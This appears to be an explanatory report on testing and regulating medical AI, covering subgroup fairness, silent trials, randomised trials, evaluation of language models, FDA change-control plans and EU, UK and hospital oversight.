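Subgroup testing repeats the same calculations for each group of patients and can uncover large differences between them. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a study by Benčević and colleagues of AI that outlines skin lesions. The AI scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 means that its outline exactly matches the reference.

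Few buyers of medical AI can look up figures like these. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices. Of these, 145 (28.7%) had results by sex and 117 (23.2%) had results by age, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. Only 183 of the 505 had a figure for sensitivity, a basic measure of accuracy.

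*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 60 of 691 devices (8.7%) had a reported bias assessment. Where the documents gave a sample size, the median was 300, which is too few for most subgroup tests. If 10% of 300 patients have the disease, and a fifth of those 30 belong to a particular group, the test includes only six cases from that group. A system that catches only 60% of cases in the group would still catch at least five of the six nearly a quarter of the time, giving a measured detection rate of 83% or more.

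Windecker and colleagues also recorded which devices their makers later recalled, and their counts allow a rough comparison:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Documents state there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Documents don't say | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The recall data don't establish that clinical studies prevent recalls, because devices also differ in other ways that could affect recalls. Two-thirds of the recalled devices combined software with physical equipment, compared with about a quarter of the others, and equipment can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Older devices have also had more time to develop problems.

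Abulibdeh, Celi and Sejdić (2025) argue in *The illusion of safety* that US approvals of AI devices may give clinicians and patients a false sense of security. They found that public documents often left out how developers tested a device, on whom, and what they did about bias. They want developers to disclose the make-up of their training data and test across demographic groups, and independent auditors to examine devices before and after approval. They report few figures of their own, but Windecker's support their complaint about disclosure. Neither paper shows that the tests never took place, because a company may have run them and left them out of the public summary, though a hospital choosing between two products would be no better informed in that case.

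### Fairness that doesn't carry over

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether a fairness gap that a developer finds and closes after testing every group stays closed at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using six training methods, some designed to reduce unfairness. Each model identified either one of three abnormalities or normal X-rays. They measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often a model missed illness. In ordinary models, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

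The models had also picked up patients' age, sex and race from the images, and those that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps. Some of the special training methods closed the gaps on the Boston data with little loss of overall performance, but fairer models were often calibrated less equally across groups.

The team then tested the models on X-rays from outside Boston. Models that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. The team examined 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. For the combination of age and fluid around the lungs, fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere almost perfectly.

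A model trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women there at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women. A developer's test at Stanford would have correctly shown that the model was fair there, but it would not have revealed the disparity in Boston.

Yang and colleagues found that models that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer at new sites than models with the smallest fairness gap at the original site. Developers who have data from only one site can use this finding to choose between models. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added synthetic training images of underrepresented groups and conditions. Either method may make a model more likely to be fair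 at a new hospital, but the hospital still has to test the model on its own patients.

Lotfinia and colleagues give a reason to check the alarm threshold before blaming the model. Suppose a model scores everyone in group B ten points higher than an equally ill person in group A, but ranks patients equally well within each group. Both groups then have the same AUC. At a shared threshold, group B gets more false alarms and group A has more missed cases.

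None of 117 chest X-ray models tested at two US hospitals had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. At one hospital, however, 107 of the models had a significant difference in false positives between groups, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 did, with a median gap of six. Another 299 models, including some trained on racially balanced data, gave the same general result.

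This qualifies Yang's finding in two ways. First, some fairness gaps may need a new threshold rather than a new model, which takes far less work. Second, Yang's team did much of its outside testing on merged data from several hospitals, and Lotfinia and colleagues warn that in such data a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between groups. But the later study didn't test whether a fairness correction made at one hospital holds at another, so it doesn't contradict Yang's main result. The same models had a much larger racial gap at one hospital than at the other, which fits Yang's conclusion.

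Changing the thresholds has drawbacks, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this or any other remedy. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Setting different thresholds by race would mean using a patient's race to decide whether an alarm sounds, which some patients would reject even if it equalised the errors. The lack of a significant difference in AUC is weaker evidence than it may seem, because AUC depends on patients who have the finding, and small groups have few of them.

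### Running silently on live patients

A silent trial can provide evidence that a system works on the hospital's current patients and equipment, which old records can't. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images of swollen kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. On a held-out fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90.

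The team then ran it silently from August to December 2020, on 523 kidney examinations from 150 children. The AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model predicted a blockage every time, so it wrongly flagged every healthy kidney.

The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Adjusting the model for these differences barely helped. Then they found that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they processed the new images and saved them as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial with 202 children, in which the AUC was 0.91.

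No held-out test could have caught this fault, because the held-out images had the same format as the training images. If the hospital had deployed the model without a silent trial, monitoring would have caught the fault quickly, but doctors would already have seen the false predictions. A silent trial can still leave a model's performance in small groups uncertain. In the second trial, sensitivity was 100% in girls, but only six examinations showed blocked kidneys in girls. A model that detects 75% of such cases would detect all six about 18% of the time.

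Other silent trials have produced smaller surprises or none. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that a model for predicting the results of a genetic test in blood cancers had an AUC of 0.77 on new patients, compared with 0.76 on old records. The new group was small, so the true AUC for new patients could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.87.

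*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent silent trial. The system uses several language-model agents to read cancer patients' notes and look for side effects of immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. The main measure was F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. On 263 old notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. It then ran silently for three months in 2025 on 884 notes and scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores also cover how severe the side effect was and whether immunotherapy caused it, so part of the drop may come from the harder test. The system matched human reviewers on severity in 62% of the notes.

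McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) present silent trials as a way to fill a gap in local evidence about performance, equity and safety. Their call for this measurement before clinical use fits co-author Alex John London's argument for putting accuracy before explanation. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, McCradden says that silent trials should eventually become mandatory. That would first require rules, since a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited by El Arab and colleagues, found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them differently and have no formal guidance.

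### Clinicians using the system, and patients' outcomes

A silent trial can't show how people respond to a system, since nobody sees its outputs. Researchers can study this safely by giving staff past cases, with and without AI help, and comparing their work. The result is evidence of how people perform with the system under study conditions.

Gallifant and colleagues did this in a randomised crossover study, in which each participant worked both ways, in random order. Seventeen research staff reviewed 20 notes. The median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four. The odds of labelling a note completely correctly rose by an estimated 45%, although the data were compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a doubling.

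Agreement between reviewers rose much more, from 0.22–0.51 without AI to 0.82–0.85 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But reviewers can agree because they all accepted the same suggestion, so higher agreement does not by itself show better work. On severity grades, agreement rose sharply while a comparison of each person's accuracy found no clear change. If the AI gets a grade wrong, reviewers who trust it may all record the same mistake, and a second reviewer no longer offers much protection.

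To find out whether patients benefit, researchers need a randomised trial comparing patients whose care involves the AI with patients whose care doesn't. This is the only test described here that directly measures whether the commitment to avoid harm is met.

Most published trials of medical AI report positive results. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 trials and found that 81% had a positive main result. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises a smaller review by Lam and colleagues, which found positive results in 77% of 39 trials. But more than half of those 39 trials took place at a single centre, 85% had small samples, and only 20.5% had a low risk of bias. A third of them reported how patients responded to treatment. Researchers may also be less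 likely to publish disappointing trials, so the share of positive results probably overstates how often AI helps.

Few products have had such a trial. HealthDay (2026) reports that 2.5% of the devices studied in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), or about 34, were linked to a registered prospective trial. The study found only three devices that had been evaluated on patient outcomes, while Windecker and colleagues counted 12 with a randomised study. These two counts cover different dates and sources, but they are compatible because a randomised study can measure how accurately doctors read scans without following what happens to the patients.

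Cost explains much of the shortage of trials. Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a sepsis alert cuts deaths among high-risk patients from 15% to 13%. With the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the trial needs about 4,700 patients in each group. Randomising wards instead of patients means nurses don't have to ignore alerts for some beds, but it requires more patients because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 200 patients per ward and a modest correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the total rises from about 9,400 to about 28,000.

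*AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to select a promising model before paying for a randomised trial, and recommends that the silent trial measure something closely related to the outcome that matters. Selecting a model this way saves money, but the randomised trial still shows only how one version performed in the participating hospitals. When the developer updates the model, someone has to judge whether that result still applies.

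### Why general-purpose language models are harder to test

A hospital can count the mistakes of a model that only looks for bleeding on head scans. A general-purpose language model is harder to test because it can do many tasks, such as summarising patient records and answering questions about drug doses. Testing ten tasks in 20 specialties, with five ways of wording each request and three languages, would involve 3,000 combinations. With 30 cases of each, the hospital would have 90,000 answers to check, which would take 15,000 hours at ten minutes an answer.

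*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) narrows the list by starting with "critical user journeys", each of which specifies who is using the model, what they want and the steps they take. The main danger differs between journeys. Someone checking symptoms at home may not learn that they need urgent care, while a doctor summarising notes may get a summary that contains an invented fact or leaves out a real one. Evaluators judge each answer for accuracy, safety and usefulness, because a correct answer can still leave out a warning or be too complicated for a patient to act on.

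Testing before release combines three methods. The cheapest is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as a medical licensing exam. It tests basic knowledge across many questions. But exam questions are tidier than real requests, and the model's training data may have included them, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

A hospital can rarely check whether a model was trained on the test cases. Lotfinia and colleagues could do so for one of their image models, because its developers had published a list of its training images. The list included 114,625 of the study's 125,992 chest X-ray test images, or 91%. The model had been trained on these images without their labels, and the researchers repeated the relevant analyses without that model. A hospital that buys access to a commercial language model usually has no such list. Its best protection is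 to write new questions from its own recent cases, which are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

The second method uses another language model as an automated rater, or autorater, which grades free-text answers against written criteria. It can also play a patient who holds back details, to test whether the model being evaluated asks for them. Autoraters tend to favour long answers and answers from models like themselves, so Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinicians to check the autoraters' grades.

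In the third method, experts grade answers themselves and also try to provoke dangerous ones, for instance by posing as a doctor to get advice the product shouldn't give. They are the best judges available, but two physicians' ratings often differ by 30% to 40% or more.

The paper suggests letting automated checks clear low-risk answers and send the rest to clinicians. Suppose 1% of the 90,000 answers are dangerous, and the checks catch 90% of those but also flag 5% of the safe ones. Clinicians then have to read about 5,300 answers, which is manageable, but the checks miss 90 dangerous ones. Nobody would know about these unless clinicians also read a random sample of the cleared answers.

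This plan is sensible, but the paper reports no study in which models that passed all three methods went on to do well in hospitals. Most of its authors work for Google, which develops such models. The paper leaves the pass marks to each product's clinical and development teams, which allows for different levels of risk but makes it hard for a hospital to compare two vendors. Existing studies also tend to test the easier tasks. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that, among 157 studies of medical systems that look up information before answering, 57% tested question answering and only 15% tested writing summaries or reports.

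A test result also depends on the whole set-up, not just the language model. Gallifant's system ran its key steps three times and used another agent to settle disagreements. When the researchers removed the repetition but kept the same underlying model, the F1 score for detecting current side effects fell from 0.92 to 0.78. A hospital that copied the system but skipped the repetition to halve the cost could not rely on the published score. The paper also appeared 15 months after its silent trial ended, which is a long time given how often vendors replace models.

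### Change that nobody foresaw

All these tests examine a system with the patients, staff and habits of one period. In the Hastings Center's *For Ethical Use of AI in Medicine, Don’t Overlook Maintenance and Repair*, the ethicist Kellie Owens argues that even a thorough ethical and technical review during design can't anticipate every harm. Health care keeps changing, and small changes in data can badly damage a model's performance.

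More careful review before release wouldn't solve this, because conditions change afterward. A committee could have studied a sepsis model throughout 2019 without foreseeing how COVID-19 would change hospital wards by April 2020. New payment rules can change what doctors record, and so change a model's inputs, even when patients are no sicker than before. Nurses who double-check a score in its first month may have stopped by its second year, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect people to keep changing how they prompt a language model as they get used to it. Some of these changes happen because the system is in use, so no study before release could have observed them.

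A system's purpose can also change. Suppose a hospital introduces a risk score to plan nursing shifts, and an insurer later uses it to decide whose stay to pay for. The ethical review may have been right about the original use, and the score may be as accurate as ever, but patients now face a harm that nobody assessed.

Owens concludes that hospitals need permanent funding and staff to maintain AI, and that patients, clinicians and ethicists should stay involved. Repair should include making amends to people a system has harmed, as well as fixing the software. Owens also wants clear responsibility for each tool, perhaps in a dedicated centre, because institutions may otherwise avoid blame by saying they could not have known.

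The argument is convincing about the limits of review, but it does not excuse a developer who releases a system with a detectable fault. Price lists several kinds of error in development, including unrepresentative data, careless programming and a poor choice of label. Developers could have seen before release that a skin application had too few images of dark skin, or that an alert relying on antibiotic orders would come late. Owens, who calls design-stage work critical, would presumably agree. The early recalls of AI devices also suggest that some faults were present from the start.

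Developers can also prepare for a kind of change without predicting the specific event. Kwong's team didn't foresee a problem with JPEG files, but their silent trial tested whether images from a working clinic might differ from those in a research archive, a possibility anyone could have foreseen. Developers can state which patients, scanners and software versions the evidence covers, so that a hospital knows when to test again. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend setting up records of inputs, predictions and outcomes before release, which makes later changes easier to detect.

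Deciding what a developer should have foreseen is harder when the whole industry made the same mistake. Before Obermeyer and colleagues published their study in 2019, it was normal practice to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Still, a developer could have compared the algorithm's rankings with patients' illnesses using data that health systems already held. A fair standard would treat a fault as foreseeable if a known method could have found it at a reasonable cost, whatever competitors were doing. That standard gets stricter as researchers publish more failures. A company that used cost this way today could not call the resulting bias unforeseeable.

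## What do regulators and hospitals require before and after release?

US law doesn't require most makers of medical AI to look for every fault that a known method could find. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices fall in the middle one. Their makers usually need 510(k) clearance, which they get by showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to one already legally on sale. Only the highest-risk class needs full approval backed by clinical evidence. Makers of new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route instead.

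A comparison with an older product can carry over that product's weaknesses. If an older alert reached the market without anyone testing whether it helped patients, a new alert may be able to match it without such a test. This helps explain why so few AI devices have evidence on patient outcomes.

Makers must report harm after release and run a quality system that documents how they design and change the product. The FDA can also use Section 522 to order the maker of a marketed device to collect more data. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) notes that the agency considers this power limited and lacks the resources to use it much more.

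The FDA reviews safety and effectiveness. Patients' consent to the use of their records is mainly a matter for privacy law and research ethics boards, and hospitals decide who is accountable for a missed case. According to Conteh and colleagues, other federal agencies each cover another area, such as health-record software, payment or deceptive marketing, and no single body is responsible for a system from design to retirement.

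### Approving changes in advance

Device law developed around products that change little after sale. A significant change normally requires a new submission, which would be slow for a model whose maker wants to retrain it every few months. In 2022 Congress let makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission.

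The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which became final in August 2025. One of the agency's examples, summarised by Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, is a patient monitor whose maker wants to retrain its model to reduce false alarms. With some invented numbers, the process would go like this:

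1. The maker describes the change. It will retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, up to twice a year, and send the same update to every hospital.
2. It writes a protocol for the data, retraining, tests and pass marks. Suppose the current model catches 90% of real emergencies. The new one must give fewer false alarms, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity must be above 85%.
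3. It assesses the benefits and risks, including bias, of each planned change and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the device.
5. The maker retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new model catches 90 of 100 emergencies, it fails, because the interval goes down to about 83%. If it catches 360 of 400, the interval stops at about 87% and it passes.
6. The maker releases the update, tells users what changed and watches performance. The plan states when it must go back to the old version.

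A maker would need a new submission to have the same monitor predict a new condition, or to release a retrained model that failed the agreed tests. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

This is one of the better parts of the US system, because the maker has to choose its pass marks before it sees the results. But if a plan let each update lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the previous version, five updates could take a model from 90% to 80% without failing a test. A fixed minimum, like the 85% above, prevents this, and the assessment of combined changes gives the FDA a chance to ask for one.

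The test data matter as much as the pass mark. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the 2025 guidance replaced, recommended test data that represent the intended patients and generally come from different sites than the training data. Using different sites makes it harder for a model to pass by learning one hospital's habits. But if clinicians at every site tend to overlook the same emergencies, those cases will often be mislabeled in the test data, and an updated model that also misses them can still pass.

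A competitor seeking 510(k) clearance by claiming equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the device as it was before any planned updates. The new product could therefore gain clearance by matching a version that its rival has since improved.

### Monitoring that the FDA recommends but doesn't require

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, recommending that applications cover data management, model development, testing and, where appropriate, a plan for monitoring performance after release. The guidance was still a draft when the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, the lower of the agency's two priority lists. Even final guidance is only a recommendation unless it cites a legal requirement.

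In September 2025, the FDA also requested comment on how to monitor AI devices, including which performance measures, data sources and tools to use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Congress then ordered the FDA to report, within 90 days of its 2026 budget passing, on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people think the existing powers are a poor fit for AI, while others think they are flexible enough.

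### Decision support that avoids review

Decision-support software for clinicians needs no FDA review if it meets four legal criteria. It must work from medical information, support a decision rather than direct it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, and it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chair of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions not in the law and held back useful products (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the agency issued the new version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size.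 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

Under one change, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Software that estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant can also qualify, but software that uses near-real-time measurements to prompt urgent care can't. As with the sepsis alarm, the distinction depends largely on whether the clinician has time to think.

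An opaque model can still qualify. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it was developed, which patients the data came from and how well it performed in studies. Most of this is evidence of reliability, like Durán's indicators, rather than an explanation of how the model works internally. But the FDA also wants clinicians to have information about the individual patient. In one of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because clinicians can't see which key variables influenced its recommendations.

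Makers have a good reason to disclose more, since disclosure can spare them a federal review. But the maker usually judges for itself whether it has disclosed enough. A clinician could receive a clear description of a badly chosen target that no regulator had examined. The maker would also be exempt from device makers' duties to monitor and report harm.

### What makers must tell hospitals

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers government-certified health-record software. Since January 2025, a company that supplies a predictive tool as part of such software has had to give users access to a standard set of facts about the tool. These include its intended use, its inputs, how the developer addressed fairness, whether anyone tested it on outside data and how often the developer will update it.

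In December 2025 the office responsible for the rule proposed removing these "model card" requirements. Conteh and colleagues' review, published in October 2026, still describes disclosure as mandatory. A hospital that wants this information for the life of a product would be wise to require it in the contract instead of relying on the rule.

The rule requires disclosure but doesn't set a quality standard, so a company can comply by revealing that its model performs poorly. The hospital then has to notice and act. A 2024 civil-rights rule required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from the decision-support tools they use.

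### Generative AI and the offer to trade

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper is not draft or final guidance and does not change any rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the main guidance came years after the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

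Sources disagree about whether any generative AI device is on the US market. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of an authorised one by June 2026, and MedTech Dive reports that no marketed device uses the technology in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model to talk with patients but follows an underlying fixed protocol. Whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device probably depends on which part of the product performs the medical function.

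A generative AI device's range of inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing, according to the FDA paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Hospitals face the same problem when they test general-purpose language models. The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on a poison ivy rash would rank low and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the ranking.

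Before release, the maker would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, through a process loosely based on how doctors qualify. Benchmarks would cover the system's medical knowledge, its decisions about when to send people for urgent care, whether it stays within its purpose, and how it performs for people with different dialects or levels of literacy. A system that sent everybody to the emergency department would fail. The maker would then confirm the results on real patients' data, through a silent trial or, for some products, a prospective study.

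The most consequential idea in the paper is a trade. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three forms of monitoring, which would catch different problems:

| Option | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
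|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the benchmarks at intervals | A change in the software, such as an unannounced update to the language model | A change in patients or in how people use the product |
| Clinicians reviewing a sample of real outputs | Errors that a clinician can recognise from the record | Rare errors, and errors the record doesn't reveal |
| Watching for drift or falling performance | Changes in whatever the hospital measures | Harm that leaves those measurements unchanged |

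Reviewing samples takes a lot of work. Suppose 1% of a product's answers are dangerous and an update doubles that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate, clinicians would need to read about 800 answers, which would take over 130 hours at ten minutes each. The FDA asks whether software agents could do some of the supervision. They could read more answers, but someone would have to check the agents.

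Many of these products depend on a language model from another company, which can change it without the device maker's involvement. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that device makers rerun a performance test every night to catch such changes. The FDA is considering a voluntary master file, in which the language model's developer would give the agency confidential information about its training data and known failures, and promise to announce updates. Device makers could cite the file in their applications. The file would help the FDA, but hospitals buying the device would still not see its contents.

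The paper doesn't settle whether makers, hospitals, clinicians or professional societies should do the monitoring, or whether the FDA has the legal power to require any of this.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and the WHO

European law covers more of the upstream decisions. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body checks most software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it goes on sale. The maker must have clinical evidence and a plan for surveillance after release. It must also report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents if the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. American reporting rules centre on individual events instead. The European requirement still depends on somebody noticing the incidents.

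The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds further duties for AI in devices that need a notified body's check:

| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The maker identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The maker updates this work using what monitoring finds |
| Data governance | The maker documents where data came from and why they were collected, checks for bias and uses sufficiently representative data | The same standards apply to data for retraining |
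| Human oversight | The maker designs the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | The hospital assigns trained people to oversee it |
| Monitoring | The maker writes a monitoring plan | The maker collects and analyses performance data, and the hospital reports risks and suspends use if necessary |

Makers can include most of this in the paperwork they already prepare under device law. Because auditing for bias can conflict with protecting privacy, the Act also allows makers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

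The Act gives patients limited rights. Its right to an explanation, and its duty to tell people that AI is helping to make a decision about them, apply only to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not most diagnostic devices. Patients could therefore ask for an explanation under the Act if a triage system gave them low priority, but would usually have to rely on other laws if a diagnostic system misread their scan. Permission to use health records is mainly a matter for data protection law.

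These duties don't yet bind device makers. The Act as passed set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028. A month later it proposed that most of the high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For now, European patients depend on device law and data protection law.

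The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since June 2025, stricter surveillance rules in Great Britain have required device makers to plan how they will collect safety data and to report serious incidents sooner. Before using new health software, hospitals in England are required by health service standards to appoint a clinical safety officer and document the software's hazards and how they will control them.

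The World Health Organization can only advise governments. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle text, images and other kinds of data, recommends that independent third parties be required to audit these models after release when they are widely used. The auditors would publish results broken down by age, race and disability. This approach relies more on outside checks than the FDA's ideas or the EU's rules, which leave makers to do much of the monitoring of their own products.

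### A hospital's own gates

A hospital can set stricter conditions than any regulator. Duke Health in North Carolina has one of the better-documented processes, which Armando Bedoya and colleagues described in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (2022). A committee oversees prediction models used in patient care, including those that federal rules don't cover. The committee was managing 52 models at the time.

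Each model goes through four phases and must meet certain conditions to move from one to the next. The team first develops the model and tests it on existing data. It then runs the model on current patients' data without using the output in their care. Next, clinicians use the model in a limited setting while the team measures whether it improves care. Finally, the model goes into general use, with a plan for monitoring it.

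This order deals with several weaknesses of device clearance. The silent phase tests the model on the hospital's own patients, and the third phase tests its effects as well as its accuracy. A hospital can also switch the model off the same day, which regulators can rarely do, because it controls the connection between the model and its records. This protects patients only if someone has clear authority to do it and staff know how to work without the model. Bedoya and colleagues describe the process, but they don't show that patients do better at Duke than at hospitals without one.

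A committee has much less control over models the hospital buys. It can run a silent trial of a vendor's sepsis alert to measure how many cases the alert catches, but the trial won't show how the vendor labelled its training cases, whether the patients consented, or which other targets the vendor considered. If the vendor won't disclose this, the hospital can use the product without knowing or go without it. A large health system may be able to insist on disclosure, but a rural hospital with one available supplier probably can't.

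Contracts can solve part of the problem. A hospital can ask for documentation of the data and labels, results for patients like its own, advance notice of updates and the right to stay on a tested version. Innolitics gives device makers similar advice about the language models they buy. The hospital then depends on a device maker that itself depends on the model's developer, and neither buyer may be able to check where the original training data came from.

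Conteh and colleagues list hospitals' unequal capacity to govern AI as one of four gaps in US regulation, along with monitoring, equity and accountability. A rule that required every hospital to follow Duke's approach would protect patients at hospitals that could afford it. Other hospitals might stop using AI, or set up committees that approve every product vendors submit.

### Should entry be easier if monitoring is better?

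In a paper published by the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, Coleman and Pencina (Duke Health's chief data scientist) argue for putting new effort into surveillance after release rather than review before it. They would keep the FDA's existing review but oppose adding a second, more extensive layer. They argue that some AI faults appear only after months of use, so more testing beforehand would delay useful products without finding those faults. The extra costs, they add, would favour rich hospitals over poor ones.

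Coleman and Pencina would concentrate surveillance on devices whose outputs can vary unpredictably and whose errors could cause meaningful harm. Some devices would periodically undergo the maker's original tests again, less often if they proved stable. For others, software would collect errors and safety problems from health records. Hospitals using the same device would share summary results in a registry, without exchanging patients' records. Participation would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join for fear of lawsuits, particularly since the maker of a hard-to-explain system may not be able to argue that the doctor understood its risks.

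Innolitics goes further and would collect most of the evidence after release, a split it describes as 90/10. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of a model and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring after release covers every version and the patients the model is actually used on, and sales can pay for it. Innolitics has an interest here, since it helps companies get AI devices cleared, but its point about the narrow coverage of studies before release is sound.

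The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA had also considered easing market entry by exempting several types of AI radiology device from the 510(k) requirement.

Critics can reply that the requirements for market entry are already fairly light. Price describes the FDA's initial review as not particularly searching, and blames both shallow scrutiny and a shortage of expertise. Weak review before release may be tolerable if strong monitoring follows, but US monitoring is also weak, and plans to improve it don't protect patients treated in the meantime.

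The FDA may also lack the power to require monitoring after release. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the testing ideas in the discussion paper fit existing law but the monitoring ideas may need new powers. If the agency relaxed its demands before release but couldn't require monitoring afterward, patients would lose one protection without gaining the other. Lenz also notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

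Repeating the maker's tests can show that a model still gives the answers it gave before, but if the original labels recorded the cost of care instead of illness, a biased model would pass every time. Coleman and Pencina allow hospitals to add their own test data, which would help if those data had better labels.

How many patients the trade puts at risk depends a great deal on how the product is released. Take the AI from earlier that flags bleeding on head scans, and suppose that it reaches the market with a sensitivity of 75% when its maker believes it is 85%. Each hospital sees 400 bleeds a year, labels arrive after a month, and a test needs 91 bleeds for an 80% chance of finding the fault:

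| How hospitals introduce the system | Time until the test result | Extra missed bleeds by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hospitals, each testing only its own data | 16 weeks | About 620 |
| 50 hospitals, pooling data | Under 5 weeks | About 170 |
| 5 hospitals, pooling data before anyone else starts | Under 7 weeks | About 26 |
| 5 hospitals, pooling data in a silent trial | Under 7 weeks | None that affect care |

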